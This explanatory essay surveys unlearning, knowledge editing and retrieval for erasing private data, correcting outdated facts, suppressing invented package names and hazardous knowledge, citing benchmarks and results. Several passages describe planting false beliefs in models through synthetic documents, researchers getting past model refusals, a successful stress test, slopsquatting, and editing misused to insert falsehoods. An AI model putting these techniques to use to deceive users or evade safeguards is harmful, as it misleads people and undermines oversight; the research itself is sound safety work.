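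The problem is worse for Wick's telephone number. Averaging over many names would give every digit a similar probability, so exposure would be very low, but the model might then generate a random number and send callers to a stranger. The method gives a good reply only if the original model tends to decline when asked about an unfamiliar name, because the averaged predictions then include those refusals. A developer should first check whether the model invents numbers for unfamiliar people and, if it does, correct this before using its predictions as a guide.

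Other researchers use the placeholder from the table above but edit the weights directly to replace a memorized contact detail with a dummy value. The advantage is that the edit targets one association, between a name and a number, instead of everything about the person. But if the dummy value looks like a real number or email address, it has the same legal problem as any other invented answer.

ROCR would be a particularly poor way to protect a private person because it attributes one real person's details to another, and both might have grounds to complain.

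### Public figures and private people

A senator has a weaker claim to erasure than Wick, because the public has an interest in what senators do. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this idea to search engines in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, and the article for the IAPP argues that it should apply, with some changes, to chatbots. A provider could then refuse a removal request from someone with an important role in public life.

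OpenAI says that it balances privacy against public interests such as access to information when it considers removal requests, and that a request doesn't guarantee removal (The Decoder, *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*).

A public figure's right to accuracy doesn't weaken in the same way. According to the IAPP article, providers should make every reasonable effort to remove false information about public figures, even when they may keep true information. A false voting record would wrong both the senator and the people who rely on it. Developers should therefore replace errors about public figures with true answers and usually leave accurate public facts alone.

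Private people have a stronger claim to erasure, and hardly anyone has a legitimate interest in a made-up replacement. A false number for Wick would waste the time of anyone with a good reason to call him, and a refusal would protect him just as well from anyone else. A false number might distract a stalker for longer, but it could also send the stalker to somebody else.

It is uncertain whether private people are also easier for a model to forget. Shah and colleagues infer that they are, because a private person has fewer connections to the model's other knowledge, but they tested only senators. The 200 people in RWKU are famous too, and Yujian Liu and colleagues drew the people for their new test from Wikipedia. TOFU uses obscure authors, but they are fictional.

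Wick's case probably differs from a senator's. Few other facts depend on his number, and nobody can work it out from his trade or hometown. The developer is therefore less likely to damage related knowledge, and has less reason to fear that related facts will reveal the number.

The forget set for a private person may be a single line in a newsletter, which gives the developer little variety to train on. If many websites copied the newsletter, the model may have memorized the line word for word. If a well-known author is also called Jonas Wick, training on the name alone could make the model deny knowledge of the author. The training questions should therefore mention the piano tuner's trade or town, and the retain set should include the author.

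This is hard to study because a public test set of private people's details would itself invade their privacy. The emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron are a partial solution, since US authorities made them public and some developers have trained models on them. They contain ordinary employees' contact details. Researchers could compare how much removing one employee's phone number damages the knowledge a model should keep with how much removing a fact about a senator from the same model does.

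Even completely erasing the number from the weights may not be enough to protect Wick. noyb notes that newer versions of ChatGPT search the web, which makes the chatbot less likely to invent a murder but gives it access to current pages. If the choir newsletter is still online, a search could bring the number back. The developer also has to apply the rule about private numbers to what the chatbot reads, and Wick should ask the choir to take the newsletter down.

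## False, outdated and true factual claims

A substitute can also correct a false claim, such as the wrong birth date ChatGPT gave for Max Schrems, which leaves users better informed instead of misled. A developer therefore has to find out whether a claim is true before choosing a method.

Suppose a model was trained while Anna Reyk was prime minister of Varland, an imaginary country, and Pavel Dorn has since replaced her. Training the model to name Dorn is a correction, because the old answer is out of date and anyone can check the new one.

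The model also repeats a guidebook's claim that King Osric is buried under Varland's cathedral. Archaeologists opened the tomb and found somebody else, and nobody knows where Osric is. Inventing another burial place would replace one error with another, so the model should answer that the place is unknown, and it can explain why. "Nobody knows, because the cathedral tomb turned out to hold someone else" corrects a visitor who has read the guidebook, which "I don't know" wouldn't do.

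Finally, a court convicted Dorn of taking bribes, and his office asks the developer to make the model answer that the court acquitted him. This would replace a true claim with a false one. Dorn's wish isn't a good enough reason to misinform everyone else who asks.

### How an edit changes the model

Knowledge editing methods change individual facts in a trained model. An edit request consists of a subject, a relation and a new object, as in (Varland, prime minister, Anna Reyk → Pavel Dorn).

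Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat some of the model's weight matrices as a memory. When the model reads "Varland", its earlier layers produce a list of numbers k, called the key. The matrix W turns the key into another list, Wk, called the value, which later layers use to produce the prime minister's name. The method searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Pavel Dorn", then changes W so that this key produces v. The simplest change that does this is

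new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

ROME uses a more refined version, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers so that it can store many facts at once.

The formula also shows how an edit can damage other knowledge. The value for a different key k′ shifts by the same amount multiplied by kᵀk′ / kᵀk. If the key for Varland is (1, 0) and the key for neighboring Ostmark is (0.6, 0.8), Ostmark's value shifts by 60 percent of the change meant for Varland, and the model may now name Dorn as prime minister of both. If Ostmark's key were (0, 1), its value would not change.

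*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across five editing methods, an edit disturbed other facts more often when their keys were closer to the key of the edited fact. A newer method, AlphaEdit, limits the damage by allowing only changes that don't affect a stored set of keys.

### Testing an edit

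*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the three usual measures of success. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, generalization is whether it also gives that answer to reworded versions, and locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each.

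| Measure | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalization | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 |

Published reliability scores are often around 96 percent, but Yang and colleagues found that the usual test is too easy. It uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at every step. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model starts with "Pablo". The test replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio", the model continues with "Coppola", and half of the answer counts as correct. The test also cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer, so any errors after that point aren't counted.

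They replaced this test with a realistic one, in which the model wrote its own full answer and another language model judged it. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on questions it had answered incorrectly before each edit.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
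| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average under realistic conditions was 38.5 percent. WISE and GRACE, which store edits in added memory, did badly mainly because the model gave the right answer and then continued with false information, which a user would also see.

Locality scores can be misleading too. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that, by one of two measures, an unedited Llama 3 model scored 35.7 percent on about half of a common test and zero on the rest, although it should have passed because nothing had changed. A developer should instead compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

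Each of these edits started from a fresh copy of the model. In practice, corrections accumulate, and when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10 percent. Newer methods may withstand more edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in the model's lookup memory, which short sequences of words activate, and its advantage over other methods persists through 5,000 edits. But if the other methods have collapsed by then, outperforming them doesn't show that EngramEdit still works well.

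### A new prime minister

Correcting one claim usually changes the right answer to several other questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues called these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and built a test called RippleEdits to measure them. The table applies the idea to Varland.

| Question | Before | After | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
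| Who is Varland's prime minister? | Anna Reyk | Pavel Dorn | The edit itself |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Center Party | Farmers' Party | Combining the edit with a fact about Dorn |
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Erik Reyk | Lena Dorn | Combining the edit with a fact about Dorn |
| Who was the prime minister's predecessor? | Jon Aske | Anna Reyk | A logical consequence |
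| Who leads the country where the River Sel rises? | Anna Reyk | Pavel Dorn | Combining the edit with a fact about the river |
| Who is prime minister of the Republic of Varland? | Anna Reyk | Pavel Dorn | Another name for the subject |
| What is Varland's capital? | Tarn | Tarn | Other facts about the subject |
| Who is Anna Reyk's husband? | Erik Reyk | Erik Reyk | Facts about the former prime minister |
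| Who was prime minister in 2023? | Anna Reyk | Anna Reyk | The historical record |

RippleEdits also tests relations that have several correct answers. If Varland appoints another minister, for example, the model should still be able to name the existing ones. RippleEdits has no separate criterion for dates, so developers have to write their own questions about them. These questions matter for outdated claims because such claims were once true. An edit that corrects one answer but makes the model deny that Reyk ever governed introduces a new error.

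The edit also can't supply facts that the model never learned. If Dorn was unknown when the model was trained, the developer has to add his party and spouse separately.

RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions about facts the model could already recall before the edit. Even so, average accuracy with methods that change the weights was between 38 and 66 percent. The edited models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but they often missed logical consequences. On questions about logical consequences, ROME's accuracy with one model was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. A prime minister is closer to the popular group, because many other facts depend on who holds the office.

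In 200 cases where a ROME edit to a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model failed to carry over, the model gave the old answer 20.5 percent of the time, declined or answered that the fact was unknown 45 percent of the time, and produced a different wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5 percent. Someone who asks about the prime minister's spouse after the edit may therefore get a name that was never correct.

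More recent methods do better, but the problem remains. Huang and colleagues made 839 edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in batches of ten. Their method, JNO, plans the new values for related facts together and skips edits that look too risky, which it did for 3.7 percent of requests.

| | Edited fact correct | Logical consequences correct | Other facts about the subject kept |
|---|---|---|---|
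| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

JNO scores about three points lower on the edit itself but much higher on related facts. That makes it a good choice for most corrections, since the developer can handle the skipped requests another way. But it still loses more than a quarter of the facts it should keep.

### Editing a fact into a refusal

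In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used editing methods to replace a model's answers with refusals such as "I don't know". Their experiments therefore test another way to do refusal training, and don't show how well a model learns a true or false replacement.

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B to forget 40 real-world facts. The scores in the table measure how much of the true answer appears in the model's reply. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

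| Method | Forgotten facts | The same facts, reworded questions | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training toward refusals | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

AlphaEdit had the best balance here, while ROME destroyed the model. Li and colleagues' results show that AlphaEdit and WISE don't perform well in all of their settings, although the paper concludes that they do. On Mistral-7B, WISE lowered the score for retained facts to 0.13. When Llama had to forget invented contracts it had recently been taught, the retained score was only 0.25 with AlphaEdit, compared with 0.80 with gradient difference.

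The editing methods ROME and MEMIT break down after too many edits. If the model should give the same refusal to every question, several questions can be joined into one and handled with a single edit. In one experiment, joining questions in groups of five reduced 80 edits to 16, and both methods then did about as well as AlphaEdit. This won't work for corrections, because each outdated fact needs its own new answer.

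Li and colleagues also had the model write a separate refusal for each question, mentioning its topic. Twenty people scored the replies from 1 to 5. They rated the tailored refusals as more relevant for both AlphaEdit and WISE, but trusted WISE's tailored replies slightly less than its earlier ones.

Editing did worse in Dahal and colleagues' test of reversed and combined questions, which included the editing methods AlphaEdit and WISE. On direct questions, AlphaEdit scored 0.487 and WISE 0.324, compared with 0.635 for NPO, where 1 means complete forgetting. Both editing methods also damaged retained facts, while NPO did not. Editing is worth testing as an unlearning method, but it isn't reliably better than the usual ones.

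### Software packages that don't exist

Language models that write code sometimes tell users to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The claim that the package exists is false, so a developer who suppresses it isn't hiding anything true.

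*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents Adaptive Unlearning, a method that repeats four steps to replace invented names with real ones.

1. The model writes code for a prompt and lists the packages it needs. A program checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI, the main index of Python packages.
2. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, using a form of NPO for the invented names. Ordinary training on all the other words keeps the rest of the reply stable.
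3. The model trains on the same replies several times before it generates new ones.
4. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it so that training doesn't cover only the original wording.

The researchers tested two DeepSeek coding models, with 7 and 16 billion weights. The coding score is the average share of problems a model solved in four standard tests.

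| | Invented names, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |
| Only reinforcing real names | 12.1% | 68.1 | 24.1% | 64.0 |
| Only suppressing invented names | 12.4% | 68.7 | 7.1% | 62.0 |

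On the smaller model, the method needed both parts, as AltPO did. In one example, the model had recommended two packages, "wsgi" and "asgi", which don't exist. During training, their probabilities fell almost to zero, while those of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose to nearly one. On the larger model, most of the effect came from suppression, but reinforcing real names preserved much more of the model's coding ability.

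These results may not carry over to new programming tasks, because the researchers trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names, then tested on 40 rewordings of those same prompts. On the smaller model, ordinary replies to instructions also drifted about 70 percent as far from the original as the package recommendations did, and only the code stayed close to the original, although the researchers describe the change as surgical.

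If a program needs five packages and each name has a 2.6 percent chance of being invented, there is still about a 12 percent chance that at least one name is invented, assuming the errors are independent. Before training, that chance would have been about 70 percent. A real package may also be the wrong one, because the check only confirms that the name is in the index.

If an attacker has already registered malicious software under an invented name, this check counts the name as real, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise developers to inspect the saved index for such packages before using it.

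The method also depends on the model sometimes suggesting a real package, because those suggestions are the only source of correct answers. When a reply contains only invented names, training suppresses them without supplying a replacement. If no suitable package exists, the model should tell the user so, and the developer would have to add examples of that reply.

### Changing the weights or supplying current sources

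A developer can also correct a model's answers without changing the model, by having a program look up current information and put it in the prompt with the user's question. This is called retrieval. For Varland, the program might add a recent news report about Dorn's election.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared retrieval with specialized editing methods on a large series of factual updates. Retrieval did far better, although each answer took more computation. When the computation per answer was equal, ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts also beat editing.

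Supplying the fact in the prompt helps with ripple effects too. Cohen and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to imagine the new fact was true. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. But they always supplied exactly the fact the question depended on, which a real search program may not find.

When asked where the Varland prime minister's spouse was born, a model may answer from memory with Erik Reyk's birthplace and never use the report about Dorn. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this common failure in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, and address it by breaking the question into steps and searching at each one. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to reason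 with updated facts, then retrieve those facts when a user asks.

*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that retrieved facts can make answers to other questions wrong if they are irrelevant, conflicting or badly ordered in the prompt. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) adds that putting facts in the prompt slows replies and that space there is limited.

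For facts that change often, such as who holds an office or what a medicine costs, retrieval is usually the better choice. The developer can update a source in minutes, undo a mistake just as quickly and show the user the source and its publication date. Changing the weights makes more sense for claims that will remain false, especially if people download the model and run it without a search program. Spracklen and colleagues argue for this approach to invented package names, since a filter would need access to the package index every time the model writes code. The two approaches also work together, because the filter has less to catch once the model has stopped inventing names.

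### Disputed claims and powerful requesters

An edit request has room for only one new answer. That is enough to update a prime minister's name, but not to explain who owns Hesk, an island that both Varland and Ostmark claim. Whichever country the developer enters, the model will present one government's position as fact. An accurate reply describes the disagreement: "Both countries claim Hesk. Varland has governed it since 1962." A developer can write such replies for training, or retrieve sources from both sides, but she can't check the replies against an index as she can with package names. Spracklen and colleagues exclude open-ended factual claims from their method because verifying them automatically is an unsolved problem.

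The developer also has to judge whether a dispute is real. Dorn may deny taking bribes, but his denial doesn't cast doubt on whether a court convicted him. The model's answer can include both: "A court convicted him of bribery. He denies the charge." If a higher court overturns the conviction, that answer becomes outdated and the developer should correct it. Until then, privacy law doesn't entitle Dorn to a correction, since the right to correction covers only inaccurate data.

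Refusing to discuss the conviction would also keep public information from voters, though a journalist might at least notice the refusal. A developer might defend a false answer if the true one would help someone cause serious injury, but sparing a politician embarrassment is not a comparable reason.

Current editing methods do nothing to prevent this kind of misuse. Half of the edits in RippleEdits are deliberately false, such as moving France's capital to London, because false edits are a convenient way to test whether a method works. Incomplete ripple effects currently offer some protection, since a model edited to say falsely that Dorn was acquitted may still describe his prison sentence. Better editing methods will make honest corrections more consistent but also make false ones harder to detect.

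Protection therefore has to come from how the developer handles requests. She should ask for evidence that the claim is false and confirm it with a source the requester doesn't control. If she relies on Varland's official records alone, Dorn's government can change the model's answers by changing the records, much as an attacker can by registering a package. Someone with no ties to the requester should approve changes to claims about public figures, and the developer should publish the old answer, the new answer and the reason for the change.

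## Hazardous technical knowledge

Some technical knowledge could help people make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. If a model gave such people false instructions, their attempts might fail, so the moral case for deception is stronger here than for a novel or a phone number. But hazardous knowledge is much harder to separate from everything else the model should know.

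### Where the hazardous part begins

Suppose hospitals sterilize instruments with an imaginary chemical called brellin, which a skilled person could also turn into a weapon. A hospital technician has to know the temperature at which brellin breaks down to store it safely. A doctor treating an exposed patient, a chemistry student and a safety inspector may need the same figure, but so may an attacker. Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, since an administrator has to understand a weakness to repair it.

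This kind of knowledge also lacks the distinctive vocabulary of a novel. The word "pathogen", unlike "Quidditch", appears in many kinds of text, including hygiene leaflets, veterinary advice and research on weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-data filter that used key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. In the data for the last phase of training, the filter flagged the 9.4 percent of documents that contained enough of these terms. A classifier trained partly on expert-labeled documents classified only about half of the flagged documents as close to the hazardous subject. A dictionary like the one for Harry Potter would therefore have changed a great deal of ordinary science.

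### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark*, the 2024 paper that introduced RMU, offered a way to test for hazardous knowledge without publishing it. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A model that can't answer them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000.

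RMU, which pushes the model's representations of hazardous text toward a random vector, initially looked successful. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) reran RMU on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 64.4 to 30.5 percent on the biology questions and from 44.3 to 27.3 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would get 25 percent on either set. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.5 percent.

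An average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. If all subjects counted equally, a 28-point fall in virology alone would lower the average by only half a point. When Gandikota and colleagues looked separately at safe subjects close to the erased material, they found slight losses with both RMU and their own method. RMU also worked poorly on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3. After unlearning, the model still answered 46.2 percent of the biology questions correctly, although its MMLU score had fallen by more than seven points.

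A model that knows nothing about biology could still score far above the 25 percent expected from guessing by noticing patterns in the benchmark's answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. A score near 25 percent may mean that training has disrupted the model's ability to compare the options, as well as removing knowledge. To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. In a second test of 1,076 questions, they hid the list of options and compared the probability the model gave each answer separately.

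Researchers still use WMDP, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (July 2026) includes it among the existing benchmarks. RMU now serves mainly as a comparison or, in ReVa, as the first step of another method. Circuit breaking, one of its successors, trains the model until its representation of a hazardous text is at a right angle to the original. Two lists of numbers are at a right angle if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. For example, training could move a representation from (3, 4) to (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking as their main comparison because it had been the hardest to undo in earlier tests.

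### Training a model to write like a novice

Gu and colleagues, who reject substitution as dishonest, also argue that it doesn't naturally extend to a field as broad as the one WMDP covers. They say it depends too much on particular entities, such as the people and places in a story. This fairly describes the Harry Potter dictionary, but a developer can also train a model toward what a person without expertise would write, which doesn't require a list of names.

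Gandikota and colleagues developed a method of this kind called ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory. The original model predicts each word of the forget set in three ways: with no introduction, after a sentence that presents the writer as an expert on the subject, and after one that presents the writer as a novice. ELM then combines the three predictions:

new probability = original probability × (novice probability / expert probability)^η, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one

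The number η controls how strongly the novice's view counts. The table shows an invented example from a harmless subject, glassblowing, with η set to 1. The sentence to complete is "To cool the finished vase, put it in the ...", and the right word is "annealer", an oven that cools glass slowly.

| Next word | Original | Novice | Expert | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
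| annealer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| shade | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| water | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The model now almost never gives the expert's answer, but it has a 43 percent chance of recommending water, which would shatter the vase. People who ask for technical help get fluent answers that contain a beginner's mistakes.

ELM trains the model toward these new probabilities and uses a retain loss to keep predictions on other text unchanged. Smaller models also need a third loss to keep their sentences readable. Gandikota and colleagues call the method erasure, but it also meets the definition of generic substitution because the new answer is what a model without the knowledge would probably generate.

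| | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
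| Qwen2.5-32B, ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

ELM and RMU did about equally well on Zephyr, but ELM did much better on Llama 3 and also worked on a larger model. The comparison between novice and expert mattered for biology. When the researchers replaced the new probabilities with random ones, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions fell only to 57.9 percent. On the cybersecurity questions, random probabilities worked nearly as well as ELM, reducing accuracy to 28.7 percent.

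ELM also reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on four-option questions about Harry Potter from 66.4 to 38.3 percent, compared with 51.0 percent for RMU and 58.6 percent for Eldan and Russinovich's method. ELM removed 68 percent of the accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing, compared with 88 percent for biology on Zephyr. If substitution only suited entities, one would expect a larger reduction for Harry Potter than for biology. The comparison is rough because the models were different and the forget set had 3,000 passages from the novels but 5,000 on biology.

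The replies are less convincing than the scores. Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by how easily another model could predict the text, and they conclude that ELM writes more fluently than RMU. This was true on Zephyr and in the Harry Potter test, but when they removed hazardous knowledge from two versions of Llama 3 8B, RMU's text was easier to predict. In one sample, someone asks how a difference between two groups of viruses affects vaccine development. The model replies with a meaningless guess and a remark that the subject sounds too dangerous to pursue, which would teach a vaccine researcher nothing.

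Gu and colleagues are right about dictionaries and lists of facts, but generic substitution can suppress answers across a whole field. It has not, however, produced a coherent alternative to the science. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that their method damages neighboring subjects and that its replies sometimes make little sense. They tested it only in English, and they warn that good scores could give developers false confidence.

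### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* intervenes earlier, by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all of the data and others only on what remained after filtering. The filter first searched for listed terms, which takes little computation. One version then ran the classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

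The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, though circuit breaking lowered the scores further. When the options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. This fits the idea that a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still exploit patterns in the answer options.

The filtered models' main advantage was durability. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not a large amount. They think the difficulty of collecting good hazardous data could hold an attacker back more than the cost of computing, but they didn't test that.

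The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, but their test of harmless biology covered only school and college courses. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the hazardous subject, yet a doctor or student would be most likely to notice gaps there. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the researchers never trained them to hold conversations.

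Filtering can't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, and the two methods together protected better than either alone, although no combination withstood every test.

### Adding false technical documents

Adding false documents might help more than only leaving out true ones. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related documents in two ways. One version contained errors meant to escape a non-expert's notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in ideas from high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the last phase of training.

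Training filtered models on the false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, though it seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the true material later. It also often raised their scores on the hazard questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even incorrect biology texts familiarized the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately left the models without a coherent false account, the same problem that Ye and colleagues found with separately invented biographies.

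Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, had earlier obtained a better result on a much smaller target. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* describes their method, which starts with a detailed description of an imaginary world where a false claim is true. A language model extracted the main facts from it, generated ideas for documents that might mention them, such as news articles and textbooks, and then wrote and revised the documents. The team then fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 of them.

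The researchers used this method to plant false information about four dangerous topics in models. The trained models still refused direct requests for help. When the researchers got past the refusals, the models almost always gave the false information instead of the truth. The models' general abilities stayed about the same, and college chemistry scores didn't fall for the two topics where the researchers checked them.

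The training may have weakened the models' refusals. A safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and one stress test that had failed against the original model succeeded against the trained ones. The trained models then gave only false instructions, so the false facts still worked as a backup. But a developer who adds false facts to a model should check that it still refuses hazardous requests.

The two experiments differ in scope as well as in how they measured success. Wang and colleagues built a consistent account of each of four narrow topics, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to rewrite thousands of documents across a field. A software error at Anthropic also suggests that consistency matters. Because of the error, the model that wrote the first drafts never received the description of the imaginary world, and the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Revising these drafts greatly strengthened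 the planted beliefs, but revision made only a modest difference once the researchers fixed the error.

Open replies also test something different from multiple-choice questions, because a model may tend to write a false answer and still pick the true one from a list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many unlearning methods leave the original information in the weights, and they propose harder tests of whether their own method does too.

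### How firmly a model holds a false fact

A false answer offers little protection if the model abandons it as soon as someone questions it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 harmless false facts, most of them on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. It compared training on synthetic documents with giving instructions in the prompt and with the editing method AlphaEdit.

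They examined whether the model applied each false fact in related tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representations resembled those of true statements. For the last test, they used a smaller Llama model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish true from false statements. They then tested the probe on a subject left out of its training. The table shows the results for synthetic documents.

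| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the model keep to it? | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Earlier event | A golfer rejected a move that he really made | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
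| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Much less often | Yes |

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Instructions in the prompt worked in ordinary tasks, but the model often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it. With synthetic documents, the model usually defended the false fact, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

Hazardous knowledge is probably closer to the bottom half of the table than to the top. A false breakdown temperature for brellin would be a technical error that conflicts with other chemistry the model has learned. The Llama model might repeat the false figure consistently but would still represent it differently from a true one. Slocum and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the statement, because the probe may be detecting the unusual style of synthetic documents. A researcher who replicated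 part of the Anthropic work suggests more broadly, in *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, that models may have only a loose collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, so no single test can settle what they believe.

The trained model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model can therefore give a user a wrong calculation even when it is able to recognize the error.

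Training a model on false facts can also affect its knowledge of unrelated ones. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion weights changed its assessment of control statements when it shouldn't have. A model with 8 billion weights was more stable on those statements, but didn't always extend the false fact to related subjects. Either outcome is a problem for a hazardous topic, because the smaller model might lose accurate knowledge of neighboring science, while the larger one might keep enough true information on related subjects for someone to notice the contradiction.

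### Whether to mislead a misuser

An attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, whereas a convincing false answer may keep him working on a plan that can't succeed, and he may never learn why it failed. False answers can also give some protection after he has got past the model's refusals. The deception would work best on people with little training, who are the people developers have worried about. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2025 statement in which Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training.

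A hospital technician may be no better at spotting the error. If the model's answer lists brellin as stable up to 90 degrees when it breaks down at 60, a technician who relies on this figure could be injured. Wang and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the model's refusals, so that someone who asks openly about a dangerous topic doesn't see the false answer. But the false fact can still appear in answers to questions that don't trigger a refusal. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model taught a false baking temperature used it when writing code for an oven and when discussing safety in commercial kitchens. Similarly, a model taught a false figure for brellin might include it in a hospital's storage checklist.

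The developer could try to falsify only the details that matter for a weapon. Brellin shows that there may be few such details. She would also need experts to confirm that the false instructions are harmless, since a failed weapon can still hurt the person making it or a neighbor. Reading 40,000 documents at two minutes each would take them more than 1,300 hours.

A determined attacker can also compare the answer with a textbook or another model. Wang and colleagues leave this question open, along with what happens when a model can search the web. A model that finds the right figure online may correct itself. Deception therefore protects least against people with the knowledge and patience to check, who may also be the most capable of causing serious harm.

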